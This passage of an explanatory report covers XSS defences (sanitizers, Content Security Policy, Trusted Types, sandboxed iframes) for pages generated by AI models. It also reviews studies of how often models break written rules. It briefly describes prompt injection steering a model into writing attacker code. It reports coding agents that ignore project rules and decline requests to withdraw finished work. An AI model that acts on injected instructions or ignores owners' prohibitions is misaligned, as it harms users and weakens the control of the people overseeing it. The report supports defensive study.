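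An attacker could send the markup in an email. The markup did nothing when the recipient opened the message, but clicking "Reply" made many webmail programs copy the message into an editor, which triggered the second parsing. Nearly all the webmail programs the researchers examined were vulnerable, including Hotmail and Yahoo! Mail, as were all the sanitizers they tested. A user had first reported the problem in 2006, as an apparently harmless fault in a browser's print preview. Nobody published its security implications until the following year.

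To avoid mutation XSS completely, a sanitizer would have to simulate how every major browser rewrites text. Some sanitizer developers added rules for the known mutations. Heiderich and colleagues put more effort into persuading browser makers to fix the rewriting, and several did. They also wrote a small script that replaced the browser's rewriting with a stricter version.

### Harmless markup and a website's own scripts

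Even if a sanitizer and a browser both find no script in some markup, a JavaScript library may later turn part of that markup into a script. Most modern websites use libraries that search the page for certain elements and act on them. For example, a library might insert the text of a button's attribute into the page as HTML. If an attacker has stored an encoded script in that attribute, the sanitizer treats it as ordinary text, but the library decodes it and the browser runs it.

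Lekies, Kotowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Code-Reuse Attacks for the Web*, called such pieces of legitimate code "script gadgets". They studied 16 popular libraries. According to the slides of the accompanying talk, *Breaking XSS mitigations via Script Gadgets*, the gadgets bypassed Chrome's filter in 13 of the libraries, Edge's filter in nine, the sanitizer DOMPurify in nine, and the sanitizer Closure in six.

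The researchers also crawled about 650,000 pages on popular websites and confirmed working gadgets on 19.88% of the domains. They simulated the flaw that would let an attacker insert the markup, so this does not mean that a fifth of the sites were open to attack. But the crawler did not log in or click on anything, so it probably missed many gadgets.

Gadgets also weaken this history as an argument for enforced limits. They defeated CSP, which the browser enforces, in between three and 13 of the 16 libraries, depending on CSP's settings. The browser correctly allowed only trusted scripts to start, but a trusted script then carried out the attacker's instructions. The package service in the OpenAI incident played a similar role when it made outside requests for the agents. Lekies and colleagues thought that fixing every filter and library might be as hard as eliminating XSS itself, and recommended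 isolating untrusted content, for example in sandboxed iframes.

### Eleven sanitizers against 12 million fragments

In *Parse Me, Baby, One More Time* (2024), Klein and Johns measured how often sanitizers and browsers parse markup differently. Their software generated 12 million fragments by wrapping a few well-known ways of starting a script at random in markup that is hard to parse. It then passed each fragment through 11 server-side sanitizers. Whenever the code that starts the script survived, the software loaded the sanitized output into the engines behind Chrome, Firefox and Safari.

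Scripts got through nine of the 11 sanitizers. Six failed with their default settings, and three more failed only when the researchers allowed additional elements, a change they assume many websites make. 19,843 fragments were harmless until a sanitizer processed them. In one case, the sanitizer decoded escaped text without encoding it again, so the browser treated the text as markup.

With default settings, the sanitizer AntiSamy let through seven of 12 million fragments, but an attacker can send one of those seven every time.

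The two unbroken sanitizers, sanitize-html and loofah, were among the least accurate at parsing HTML the way a browser does. Klein and Johns scored how closely each sanitizer's tree matched the browser's, where 1 means identical. In Chrome, loofah scored 0.22 and sanitize-html 0.39, while a sanitizer that scored 0.94 failed under relaxed settings. Unlike the others, the two unbroken sanitizers consistently encoded any text they kept, so the browser could not reinterpret it as markup. They also damaged a lot of harmless content. A filter can therefore be safe without accurately predicting the browser's parsing, if its users accept that damage.

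Klein and Johns concluded that a sanitizer on a server cannot be both accurate and secure, because the browser and the output's place in the page are unknown when it runs. Following the official standard perfectly would not solve this. Firefox did not follow the standard when handling embedded drawings, and some markup that was harmless in Chrome ran as a script in Firefox.

New cases continue to appear. In August 2026, Rogers's *4 jsoup vulnerabilities* reported another bypass of this kind in jsoup, one of the nine sanitizers that had failed. jsoup's developers had already restricted one element for the same reason, but had no equivalent protection for another. XDSoft's *Mutation XSS via MathML* describes a similar flaw in Jodit, a text editor for web pages.

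### Making JavaScript itself safer

Facebook and Google had a harder problem when they wanted to run other people's small applications inside their own pages. Removing the scripts would have left nothing to run, so they tried to restrict the language instead. Facebook's FBJS rewrote an application's code so that it could not interfere with the rest of the page. ADsafe, by the programmer Douglas Crockford, banned the risky features of JavaScript and checked that a program did not use them. Google's Caja translated programs into a form that could reach only the objects the host page supplied.

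These systems were closer to sandboxes than to filters, because the application could use only what the host had granted. But the barrier was itself JavaScript, in the same page as the code it was meant to contain. Its developers had to account for every feature of the language in every browser, including features added after they designed it. By contrast, a browser can separate two pages without analyzing what their code does.

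Facebook eventually moved outside applications into iframes, where the browser handles the separation. ADsafe never became widely used. Google stopped maintaining Caja and archived it in 2021, after researchers had reported several vulnerabilities. Other software kept using its code. Two of the sanitizers that failed in Klein and Johns's default tests came from Caja and had no maintainer to fix them.

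### Sanitizers inside the browser

A sanitizer that uses the browser's own parser does not have to predict how the browser will read the text. *DOMPurify* (Heiderich, Späth and Schwenk, 2017) presents a sanitizer that runs in the page and works on the tree the browser has built. But developers typically give the clean text it returns back to the browser, which parses it again and may read it differently. *Why the Sanitizer API is just setHTML()* (Braun) describes a newer design that avoids this second parse. The browser parses the text, removes everything that is not on an allowlist, and puts the resulting tree directly into the page.

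Firefox 148, released in February 2026, was the first browser to ship the standard Sanitizer API, according to Mozilla's *Goodbye innerHTML, Hello setHTML*. Sources disagree about Chrome and Edge. Google's *Safe DOM manipulation with the Sanitizer API*, on web.dev, lists support in both from version 146, but WebDX's *Sanitizer API*, a community tracker, still marked both as unsupported in June 2026. Both sources agree that Safari lacks it, so for now most public websites also need a library such as DOMPurify.

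The sales dashboard could use the API to display customers' comments with their bold text and links intact. But using it on the whole page would remove the scripts that draw the charts. The API also cannot account for what a website's libraries will do with the elements it keeps, so script gadgets remain a risk.

### A model writes the code it has to keep safe

Most of these filters failed because the program that checked the text and the program that ran it interpreted the text differently. The XSS Auditor is the main exception, since its biggest problem was that it could not determine where a script had come from.

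A model that follows a prohibition is in a much better position than a filter because it writes the code itself, whereas a filter has to deal with whatever markup arrives, including scripts disguised to get past it. If the dashboard has to show customers' names, the model can use a browser function that inserts them as plain text, so it doesn't matter how a browser would parse a strange name. The results of Cohen and Evans also matter less for the model, because it can stick to simple programs whose behaviour is easy to predict.

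If the model writes its own filter, the old weakness returns. Asked to display formatted comments safely, it might write a few lines of code that delete suspicious words, as MySpace did. Experienced programmers make this mistake too. Klein and Johns cite a Google report in which more than half of the XSS flaws traced to scripts running in the browser were attributed to sanitizer bugs. A good written rule would require the model to use the browser's sanitizer or a maintained library and never to write its own.

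The model also has to check code when it copies a template from the internet or reviews another model's work. It has to predict what that code will do in a browser, and its author may have written it to mislead. A model can recognize many disguised scripts, but it does not run the browser's parser. Its knowledge of browsers comes from training and the documentation it reads, and can become outdated as browsers change.

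Prompt injection removes the advantage of having the model, rather than an attacker, write the code. Attackers had to hide their scripts from MySpace's filter, but an attacker who steers a model can have it write the script. The closest precedent is Internet Explorer 8's filter, which attackers used to disable a website's protections. That filter could alter only text that matched its patterns, whereas a steered model can write any code the attacker describes.

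## Browser-enforced limits and how websites use them

Browser makers recommended Content Security Policy (CSP), among other defences, when they gave up on XSS filters. With CSP, the browser checks a website's rules just before a script runs or a page opens a connection. Browsers do this reliably, but each website has to write its own rules, and most policies now in use would not stop an injected script.

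### How a Content Security Policy works

A website usually sends its policy in a response header, a line of text the browser receives before the page. Each directive in the policy covers one kind of activity. The script-src directive lists the allowed sources of scripts, and connect-src lists the addresses those scripts may contact. Other directives cover images, forms, frames and so on.

Suppose the sales dashboard's policy permits scripts from the company's own address and connections to the company's data service. The browser then works through the page like this:

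1. It reads the policy before it runs anything.
2. When it meets a script stored at some address, it compares the address with script-src. If there is no match, it skips the script and logs an error.
3. When it meets an inline script, which is one written directly into the page, it refuses to run it, because there is no address to compare. It also ignores code attached to a button or an image.
4. When a running script tries to open a connection, it compares the destination with connect-src and refuses if there is no match.

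Step 3 provides most of the protection against XSS, because an attacker who plants a script in a customer name field usually plants an inline one. Step 4 keeps a password in the page from being sent to an outside server.

Each directive is an allowlist, but the policy as a whole is closer to a denylist, because the browser permits any activity that no directive covers if the website has set no default. A dashboard with a strict connect-src and no rule about images could still leak the password, since a script can put it in the address of an image it asks the browser to load. This is Schneider's problem of having to name every way of sending data. The default-src directive covers most kinds of loading at once, but it does not stop a script from sending the browser to a different page.

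A page can have several policies, and the browser enforces all of them, so the strictest rule applies. HTTP Archive's *Security*, a chapter of the 2025 Web Almanac, describes this in its survey of how websites use such protections. This behavior is valuable for generated pages because any policy a model writes into a page can only tighten the one the host sends in the header.

### Inline scripts, nonces and trusted hosts

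Many websites rely on inline scripts and would break if a policy blocked them all. The quick fix is to add the keyword `unsafe-inline` to `script-src`, which lets every inline script run, including an attacker's. The browser then cannot determine where a script came from, which was also the XSS Auditor's problem.

A nonce solves this by letting the server mark its own scripts. The server picks a random value each time it sends the page and puts that value in both the policy and the tag of every script it meant to include. Google (2020) describes the nonce as a secret that attackers do not know. Someone who planted a script in the order form last week could not have predicted today's value, so the browser does not run it. A policy can also list hashes, which are short fingerprints of the exact scripts it permits.

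Older policies mostly listed trusted hosts instead, and this worked badly. *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!* (Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues, 2016) reports a search of about 100 billion web pages that found policies on roughly 1.7 million hosts. Automated checks showed that an attacker could get around 94.72% of the distinct policies. In 75.81%, the host list alone let an attacker through, according to *We Broke all CSPs and You Won’t Believe What Happened Next!*, HITB's summary of a conference talk on the same research.

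The websites had written allowlists, the approach Ranum favored, but each entry permitted far more than its author intended. A trusted host may serve thousands of files, and an attacker needs only one that can be misused. Some hosts return whatever text a visitor supplies as a script. Others store old libraries that treat ordinary markup as instructions, much like the script gadgets that Lekies and colleagues studied. Report URI's *Google chose CSP* recounts that 14 of the 15 hosts that websites most often trusted for scripts had something an attacker could abuse.

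The 94.72% figure counts each distinct policy once, however many websites use it, so it is not the share of websites at risk. A bypass also helps only an attacker who has already found an XSS flaw on the site. In that case, nearly all of these policies would have failed to stop the attack.

Weichselbaum and his colleagues proposed combining nonces with a new keyword, strict-dynamic. A script with the right nonce can then load other scripts, which the browser also trusts, and the browser ignores the list of hosts. This suits websites whose advertising or analytics scripts load others that the site's developers have never seen. One drawback, according to Weichselbaum (2024) in *Google's Recipe for Scaling (Web) Security*, is that the spreading trust leaves some XSS possible, for instance if an attacker can influence which script a trusted one loads. Chromium's *Web Mitigation Metrics* therefore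 uses two grades. A policy is "reasonable" if it relies on nonces or hashes, avoids unsafe-inline and restricts a couple of other directives. The higher grade also requires it to avoid strict-dynamic.

A nonce shows where a script came from but not what it does. If a model writes the whole dashboard and the server gives every script in it a nonce, a harmful script from the model gets one too. So script-src mainly protects generated pages from scripts that attackers inject through flawed code, such as a dashboard that mishandles a customer's name. The server has to attach the nonces before it adds customers' data, or it may approve an attacker's script along with the model's. The limits that help against harmful code from the model are those on what a running script can reach.

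### Trusted Types

In a DOM-based XSS attack, the website's own script takes text from somewhere an attacker controls, such as the end of a web address, and passes it to a browser function that turns text into part of the page. Weichselbaum counts more than 60 browser functions that are unsafe in this way. The attack is named after the DOM, the tree of elements that the browser builds.

Trusted Types is a browser feature that closes these routes. When a website turns it on with a CSP directive, the browser stops accepting plain text in the dangerous functions and requires a special object instead. Scripts can get that object only from a function that the developers designate, which might sanitize the text first. Reviewers can then check that one function instead of the whole application, as Google pointed out in a 2021 report on its experience with the feature.

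The browser doesn't check whether the chosen function makes text safe. A developer in a hurry, or a model that has to make a page work under Trusted Types, could write one that approves all text unchanged, and the browser would accept the objects it returns. Whoever hosts generated pages would do better to supply the function than to let the model write it.

### How an iframe sandbox works

An iframe is a page displayed inside another page. If the outer page adds the sandbox attribute to the frame, the browser removes nearly all the inner page's permissions. The inner page can't run scripts, submit forms, open pop-up windows or send the whole tab to another address. The outer page can restore permissions one at a time, each with its own keyword. WebKit, the project behind Safari's engine, has a demonstration page where visitors can watch each action fail, then succeed once they restore the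 matching permission.

The sandbox is a true allowlist. HTTP Archive observes that it blocks any feature that isn't listed, which makes it hard for browser makers to add new restrictions to it without breaking existing frames.

The browser also gives a sandboxed page a unique origin that matches no other, so the same-origin policy cuts the page off from every website, including the one it came from. If the company puts the dashboard in a sandboxed frame and re-enables only scripts (allow-scripts), the charts work, but the dashboard's scripts can't read the surrounding page or use the viewer's login there.

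A second keyword, allow-same-origin, lets the framed page keep the origin of its address. This is harmless alone, because the page can't do much with its origin without scripts. But W3C warns that if the framed page has the same origin as the outer page and gets both keywords, it can remove the sandbox attribute. The same-origin policy then lets its scripts change the outer page, including the frame element that holds the attribute. Once the attribute is gone and the frame reloads, no sandbox restrictions remain. An attacker might not bother, since scripts with access to the outer page can already do most of what an attacker wants.

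The combination is much safer when the two pages have different origins. The framed page keeps its own origin, so it can save settings or stay logged in to its own service, but the same-origin policy separates it from the outer page. Google puts untrusted content on separate "sandbox" domains, such as googleusercontent.com, for this reason. Its reward programme generally doesn't pay for XSS flaws on those domains, because a script running there normally can't reach anyone's sensitive data.

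A separate domain needs some planning, because if every customer's generated pages share one address, they also share an origin, and one page may be able to read what another has saved. W3C adds that a sandboxed frame is of little help if an attacker can persuade someone to open the hostile page outside the frame. A separate domain also covers that case.

Neither arrangement stops data from leaving. A sandboxed dashboard that runs scripts can still contact any server on the internet, so the host needs a Content Security Policy (CSP) to restrict network access and the sandbox to protect everything around the page.

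### What websites have set up

HTTP Archive's 2025 survey, which covered well over 20 million pages, found CSP on 21.9% of sites, up from 18.5% the year before. Most of the policies did not restrict scripts. Their most common uses were to make the browser switch to encrypted connections and to stop other sites from framing the page. Both are worthwhile, but neither prevents XSS. About 92% of the policies with a script-src directive contained unsafe-inline.

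The security researcher Scott Helme has crawled the million most popular sites daily since 2016. He founded Report URI, which sells CSP monitoring. The company's *10 years of watching the web* examined 170,057 policies from 819,002 sites that responded on 13 June 2026, and found unsafe-inline in 46.8% of them. CentralCSP, which also sells CSP services, reports a third crawl, of 521,442 domains, in *State of the Web*.

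| Survey | Sites with CSP | Policies with unsafe-inline | Policies with a nonce |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTTP Archive, 2025 | 21.9% | about 92% of those with script-src | about 20% of those with script-src |
| Report URI, June 2026 | 20.8% | 46.8% of all policies | 24.7% of all policies |
| CentralCSP | 22.0% | 37.1% | 5.4% |

The surveys found nearly the same share of sites with a policy. Their figures for unsafe-inline use different denominators. HTTP Archive's 92% is a share of the policies that have a script-src directive, while Report URI's 46.8% is a share of all policies. If 50 of 100 policies had script-src, and 46 of those 50 contained unsafe-inline, the first method would give 92% and the second 46%.

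That accounts for most of the gap, but probably not all of it. Dividing by all policies should make every share smaller, yet Report URI's figure for nonces is higher than HTTP Archive's. The two crawls must also differ in which sites they reached or how they counted. Report URI's figure for unsafe-inline may include policies that use the keyword only for styles, which is much less risky than using it for scripts.

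Neither number is the share of policies that let an injected script run. Modern browsers ignore unsafe-inline when the policy also has a nonce, and some websites include both on purpose so that the site still works in very old browsers. In HTTP Archive's data, 92% of policies with script-src have unsafe-inline and 20% have a nonce, so at least 12% must have both. Between 72% and 80% therefore have unsafe-inline and no nonce, though a few of those will have hashes, which also switch the keyword off. For Report URI, the same subtraction gives 22% to 47%. This lower range doesn't show that the policies are safer, because it is a share of all policies, including those without any rule about scripts, which also let an injected script run.

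All three surveys examined websites' policies from the outside and attempted no attacks. CentralCSP points out that a survey of headers can't establish whether a website generates a fresh nonce for each visit, and an attacker can copy a nonce that never changes.

HTTP Archive found the sandbox attribute on 22.7% of iframes. Of the sandboxed frames on mobile pages, 98.5% were allowed to run scripts and 97.8% were allowed to keep their own origin, so at least 96.3% had both permissions. W3C warns about this combination, but it undoes the sandbox only when the framed page shares an origin with the page around it. Websites mostly frame advertisements, videos and other content from elsewhere. HTTP Archive describes allow-same-origin as making the framed page part of the outer page's origin, but the keyword only lets the frame keep the origin it already had. HTTP Archive didn't report how many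 of these frames shared an origin with the page around them, so we can't tell how many of the sandboxes are useless.

Most of these sandboxes still restrict fairly little. Around 70% to 75% also allow pop-ups, but fewer than 30% allow the frame to redirect the whole tab after a click. Websites seem to use the sandbox attribute mainly to stop advertisements from hijacking the page, and much less to contain code they think is hostile.

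### Why policies stay weak

The number of popular sites with a CSP rose from 1,365 in August 2015 to 170,057 in 2026, according to Helme's *Top 1 Million Analysis June 2026*. Making a policy strict is much harder than adopting one.

To drop unsafe-inline, developers have to find every inline script on the site and give it a nonce. They also have to rewrite the code attached to buttons and images, since it can't carry a nonce. On an old site, this may mean editing hundreds of templates written by people who have since left. Report URI argues that keeping unsafe-inline is then a rational choice, because missing one script breaks the site, quite possibly on the payment page.

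Third-party code makes a site's script policy even harder to maintain. An advertising script may load four other scripts, then a different four the next month. The site's developers can't add nonces to scripts they don't control, and they add more hosts to their trusted list each time something stops working. Some websites also trust domains that are misspelled or have expired, which anyone can register.

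CSP has a trial mode for this problem, called report-only, in which the browser blocks nothing but sends the website a report of whatever it would have blocked. Helme found 9,979 sites using it in June 2026. Many sites that try the mode never enforce a policy. Report URI attributes this to developers lacking information about what runs on their pages, which is information the company sells. That explanation may still be right, but a developer could also have all the necessary reports and no time to fix what they describe.

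Website operators sometimes think they have a protection when they don't. HTTP Archive found 5,564 pages with a tag meant to prevent framing, but browsers ignore that particular setting when it is placed inside the page. The pages still work and visitors don't complain, so the operators may not notice.

The protections that spread quickly were mostly ones that another company turned on for the sites. According to Report URI, 289,021 sites now send a header that asks browsers to report certain errors, up from around 12,000 in 2020. About 97% of them direct the reports to Cloudflare, which delivers web pages for other sites and turned the feature on by default. Trusted Types may be following the same pattern. Only 0.2% of the policies in Report URI's crawl require it, but in HTTP Archive's much larger crawl, 12% of the mobile policies consisted of an identical Trusted Types header with the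 same reporting address. HTTP Archive had no explanation, but the simplest is that a single operator added the header to a large number of pages.

### Google's experience with strict policies

Google had good reason to go further with these mechanisms than almost anyone. It had paid outside researchers more than $1.2 million for XSS reports in two years (Spagnuolo, Weichselbaum and Ross, 2016). It then put nonce-based policies on its own products and later added Trusted Types. By July 2024 it enforced strict CSP on more than 900 applications and Trusted Types on about 600, according to Weichselbaum's talk.

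Report URI says XSS fell from 30% of Google's reward payouts in 2018 to 4.1% in 2023. Weichselbaum's *Modern security features for web apps* gives Google's own figure for 2018 as 35.6%. By Report URI's figures, XSS's share of payouts fell by roughly 86%, but Report URI mistakenly describes this as a fall of that size in Google's most expensive class of flaw. A share can also fall because the company started paying more for other things.

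Counts of flaws are better evidence, and they support the same conclusion. Weichselbaum recalls that data from 2020 showed more than 100 XSS flaws a year. Google's *Secure by Design* reports that XSS has since fallen by more than a factor of ten, even though the company now has more applications and pays researchers more for each report. The strongest result is that, over three years, researchers reported fewer than one XSS flaw a year in total across several hundred applications built on Google's hardened frameworks, which are shared foundations with the security features already in place.

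The browser's limits don't account for all of this. The hardened frameworks turn on 21 controls, several of which act before the code reaches a browser. One is a template system that safely inserts data such as customers' names by default, and another is a check that stops an application from being built if its code uses one of the dangerous functions. An attacker could plant a script in a page only if the template system, a second server-side control and the CSP all failed. Google published no comparison that separates the effects of these layers. Two years after Google announced strict CSP, XSS still made up about a third of payouts, which suggests that strict CSP was not enough by itself, although many applications had not yet adopted it.

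Google reviewed DOM-based XSS flaws that its automatic code checks had missed and judged that Trusted Types could have prevented at least 61% of them. This is a retrospective estimate by the feature's inventors, but it fits Weichselbaum's reason for having both kinds of control, which is that the browser can still catch code loaded while the page is running when a check of the program's text misses it.

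Google had also tried written prohibitions for human developers. Weichselbaum ranks ways of getting developers to write secure code by how well they work across a large company, and puts training, documentation and security reviews near the bottom, below safe functions and frameworks. Asking developers to add a CSP also worked poorly. He warns that a security team that files hundreds of these requests will probably get policies that attackers can bypass. Developers did better when the security team gave them a finished module with the right policy in it. He is describing his own team's strategy, so he is hardly neutral, but the weak policies on the wider web fit his warning.

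### Old websites and new generated pages

Weichselbaum reports that Google found browser limits much easier to enforce in new code than in old. A new application such as Gemini gets strict CSP and Trusted Types from its framework and needs no separate web security review before launch. Older applications required work that few companies have the resources to do. The security team had to list them all, collect reports of what a policy would break, fix the common problems and then turn on enforcement gradually. In 2023 alone, the team brought strict CSP to 166 more services and Trusted Types to 176, and removed 438 dangerous assignments from old code.

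A newly generated page has no old templates or advertising contracts to accommodate, so the software that displays it can send one policy with every page, as Anthropic does for the pages Claude publishes. The host can let all inline scripts run, without telling good ones from bad, and contain them with a separate origin, a sandbox and a block on outside connections. Allowing them all would be a serious weakness on a bank's website. The unsafe-inline figures from ordinary websites are therefore a poor guide to whether a site that hosts generated pages is safe.

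Written instructions can still help the model write pages that work under the policy. The host can tell it to keep its scripts inside the file and fetch nothing from elsewhere. If the model breaks these instructions, a chart fails to appear, the user complains and the model rewrites the page. If the instructions were the only safeguard, the same mistake would produce a page that works but contacts an outside server, and probably nobody would notice.

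This advantage lasts only while the host keeps its policy strict. Users will want maps, fonts, live prices and popular chart libraries, each of which requires trusting another domain. If the host allows enough of them, it will end up with the kind of list that Weichselbaum and colleagues found easy to bypass in 2016. It can avoid some of these additions by storing its own copies of common libraries or fetching data for the page, but both take more work than adding a line to the policy.

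If the company copies its dashboard to its own website, the host's CSP header does not go with it, and nearly four in five websites have no CSP to replace it. The exporting software could write a policy into the file itself so that it stays with the page, but only about 0.6% of the pages in HTTP Archive's survey include a policy that way.

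## Do models obey prohibitions when nobody is attacking them?

In tests where nobody was trying to trick them, models broke written rules between about 0.2% and 100% of the time. Breaking a rule about credentials only once in 1,000 pages would be an unusually low rate. Much of the variation comes from what the rule asks the model to do.

### Why models say a forbidden word

The simplest prohibition bans a single word. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, tested such bans on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. Each of the 2,500 prompts had one obvious one-word answer, such as "Paris" for the capital of France. Rana measured how likely the model was to give that answer, then told it not to use the word and collected 16 answers to each prompt. The forbidden word appeared in 5% of answers when its original probability was below 20%, and in 44% when that probability was 80% or more.

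The ban still helped with the most likely words, which the model would otherwise have said at least 80% of the time. It made almost no difference on average for the least likely words, because it slightly lowered their probability for most prompts but sharply raised it for a few.

Rana fitted a curve to these results. If P₀ is the probability of the word without the ban, the chance of a violation is

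σ(−2.95 + 2.76 × P₀), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

This gives about 5% when P₀ is 0 and 45% when P₀ is 1. The curve describes averages, and individual prompts vary widely around it.

Rana also looked inside the model to find out why some bans fail. A language model passes text through a series of layers, 28 in this case. Each layer adds to a running result, which the model finally converts into a probability for every possible next word. Rana did this conversion after each layer to track the probability of the forbidden word. It stayed close to zero until the last six layers, then rose whether or not the model ended up obeying the ban. When the model did obey, the probability fell again before the end.

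At this stage, attention in each layer, which brings in information from the rest of the text, including the ban, lowers the forbidden word's score. The layer's feed-forward network, which processes the information at the current position, raises it. For likely words, the feed-forward network in the final layer raised the score by 12.4 in failures and 9.7 in successes. Attention lowered it by 0.8 in failures and 1.2 in successes.

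Rana tested whether the ban takes effect in the late layers by replacing their outputs with those from a run without the ban. Where the ban had worked, this raised the forbidden word's probability by up to 38 percentage points.

Naming a banned word can make a model more likely to say it, as users often suspect. The ban raised the word's probability in 27% of failures, compared with 13% of successes. In the other failures, it lowered the probability too little or barely changed it. Rana suggests banning a category, such as cities, instead of naming the word, but has not tested this. These figures come from a corrected version of the paper, for which Rana reran every experiment after finding errors in the original.

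The test is harsh because the ban rules out the right answer and the model must answer in one word without reasoning first. Coding tasks usually leave another way to do the job. For example, a model forbidden to put the database password in a sales dashboard can still build the page with saved figures.

### Rules that go against a model's habits

Models also followed coding rules less often when the rules went against their habits. In *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation*, Tang (2026) gave models 12 programming tasks with six rules each and scored the code automatically. One model designed the program, another wrote it and a third reviewed it. The code followed 99.8% of the rules that matched how models usually write and 90.5% of those that did not. Only one of the 47 failures involved a rule that matched the models' habits.

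The 90.5% is an average across very different rules. Of the 47 failures, 36 came from two web page tasks whose rules banned the models' usual way of setting colours and layout. The models broke those two rules in 81% and 90% of runs. In the first task, another rule required everything to be in a single file, which made the styling rule impossible to follow, so the test's design partly explains the failures. The models had little trouble with most of the other rules that went against their habits.

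A follow-up that tested one model on eight more bans had a similar result. The model broke only the ban on Python's urllib library, but it did so in all nine runs. It fetched web pages by another method, which was the purpose of the ban, but then used urllib to split web addresses into their parts. It may have thought the ban applied only to fetching pages with urllib. Tang suggests that a ban on a whole library is easier to break than a ban on one specific function.

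Tang tested whether the format of a rule affects compliance and found no detectable difference. Compliance was 97.2% with terse tags, 96.3% with short phrases and 97.0% with full sentences. Reformatting a rule that keeps failing therefore probably won't fix it, though Tang did not test more emphatic wording.

This suggests that models may break the rule about credentials. Example programs often connect to a database with the password written directly into the code, so a model may do the same by default when a user asks for charts that refresh themselves, even though the rule forbids it.

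### Blocking words as the model writes

Software can also enforce a ban while the model is writing. A model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each step, the model gives every possible token a score, and the surrounding software picks one of the high-scoring tokens. If the software sets a forbidden token's score to minus infinity, the model cannot write that token, however high its original score was.

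*Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) compared this method of enforcement with a written ban, using the party game Taboo, in which a player has to describe a word without saying it or certain related words. On 194 Italian cards, only 34.0% of the descriptions from Google's small model gemma-3-4b-it were valid when the prompt did not mention the forbidden words. A ban in the prompt raised this to 91.2%, and enforcement raised it to 98.5%. The written ban therefore accounted for most of the improvement, and enforcement removed about five-sixths of the remaining failures.

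When OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b was given a written ban, 97.4% of its descriptions were valid if it reasoned in writing before answering, compared with 72.2% if it did not. A model that reasons first can try out a description and notice a forbidden word before giving its answer. People also did better when they had time to write, though the two groups of descriptions were for different cards. Of their written descriptions, 97.5% were strictly valid, compared with 82.1% of their spontaneous spoken ones.

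The reasoning version of gpt-oss-20b produced fewer valid descriptions under enforcement than under the written ban. Its descriptions were valid 92.3% of the time when the software blocked a fixed list of tokens, and 87.1% of the time when the software waited for a complete forbidden word, then went back and replaced it. Nearly all the remaining failures under enforcement were descriptions that gave away the answer. The software had not been set to block the answer, and any denylist will miss whatever isn't on it.

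The fixed list also blocked too much. One card's forbidden phrase included the Italian words for "for" and "the", so the software blocked 2,171 tokens, including common prepositions. Even so, people guessed the answer from 38% of the descriptions written under enforcement, compared with 23% of those written under a ban in the prompt. Candussio and colleagues think a model with a written ban becomes too cautious and leaves out useful detail.

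For code, blocking tokens would suit a ban on a function with a fixed name. It would work less well for a ban on writing a password, which a script can put together from pieces, or on deleting a folder, which a program can do in many ways.

### Agents that never look up the rules

In these experiments the rule was always in the prompt, but a coding agent may first have to find it. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) tested four agents on 106 reported problems from 49 open-source projects that have rules about AI-written contributions. Some projects ban such contributions, and others require the contributor to disclose the use of AI or to run certain checks first. The agents opened the file containing the rule in only 12 of the 347 runs where the software did not load it automatically. In 242 of the 248 violations, the agent never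 opened that file.

Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, built a benchmark called SWE-CC that turns 823 rules from the documentation of 12 projects into automatic checks. They gave agents 500 bugs to fix, told them where the documentation was, and told them to read it before starting. The agents tried to fetch it in 28.9% of runs and obtained any of the rules in only 12.6%. They followed between 51.8% and 63.8% of the rules that applied, depending on the model and the software around it. Much of this compliance must have been habit, since the agents had mostly not read the rules. They followed about 84% of the rules on programming style, which models tend to pick up in training.

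The researchers then put the rules in a file inside the project. The agents opened it in 91.6% of runs, and compliance rose by about nine points on average. In runs that fixed the bug, an average of 22.6 rules applied, and the number the agent broke fell only from 7.7 to 6.6.

The file helped most with rules a model could not have guessed. Compliance with rules about commits, which are saved sets of changes, rose from about 60% to nearly 90%. One project, for example, limits the first line of a commit's description to 71 characters. Compliance with rules about AI use, such as disclosing it, rose only from 15% to 27% with one kind of agent software and from 21% to 31% with the other.

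The length of the file may explain some of the remaining failures. Projects had up to 167 rules each, and only about a quarter of them applied to a typical task. Anthropic's advice to keep context files short suggests that models perform worse with long lists of rules. The automatic checks also make mistakes, since two human reviewers accepted only 87% of the checks in a sample.

### Rules that add work and rules that stop it

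Yang and colleagues tried three ways of improving compliance. In the context file, they either reminded the agent that the project had a policy on AI contributions or quoted the relevant rule. In a separate test, they let the agent finish, then told it which rule it had broken and asked it to fix the problem. The table gives the range across the four agents. Its last row includes runs that complied at first as well as those that complied after the feedback.

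| Help given | Refused banned work | Disclosed AI use | Ran required checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 17–40% | 4–92% |
| Reminder that a policy exists | 0–3% | 14–60% | 8–84% |
| Rule quoted in the context file | 0–10% | 20–77% | 8–92% |
| Feedback after a violation | 0–23% | 55–97% | 90–100% |

Feedback fixed almost all failures to run checks and most failures to disclose, though GPT-5.3-Codex reached only 55% on disclosure because it often credited another company's model. But the models rarely obeyed a ban quoted in the context file. GPT-5.5 declined the work in three of 30 runs, and the other three models never did. When the researchers asked agents to withdraw finished work, Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed in seven of 30 cases and GPT-5.5 in none.

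Yang and colleagues conclude that agents accept instructions that extend their work and resist instructions that undo it. They suspect that training rewards agents for finishing tasks and never for stopping. GPT-5.5, the strongest of the four models, fits this explanation. It ran the required checks in 92% of runs without any help but was the least willing to withdraw.

However, these bans are an extreme kind of prohibition. The user asks the agent to fix a bug and the project's owners forbid the whole task, so the agent can obey the owners only by refusing the user's request. A rule against putting credentials in a page doesn't create this conflict, because the model can obey it and still deliver a dashboard. The agents also only prepared their contributions in a test environment, and a real user could still have decided not to submit them. GPT-5.5's record after feedback is harder to excuse,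 because by then the agent had been directly asked to withdraw.

Each model was run only about 30 times, so zero refusals is compatible with a true refusal rate as high as 11.6%. Even that rate would be far too low for a project that wants its ban obeyed. Yang and colleagues recommend controls outside the agent, such as required human review or software that automatically closes AI-written contributions.

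### Rules in real projects

In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary work rather than benchmark tasks chosen by researchers. They collected context files from public projects and the commits that Copilot, Claude Code and Codex made while each version of a file was in force. For each instruction, a model then wrote a script that checked from the changed files whether the agent had complied.

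This works only for instructions whose effects are visible in the saved files. A script can check whether names follow a certain style, but not whether the agent ran a particular tool before saving the files. The researchers kept 2,053 of nearly 15,000 candidate instructions after dropping those that were vague, impossible to check or irrelevant to every commit.

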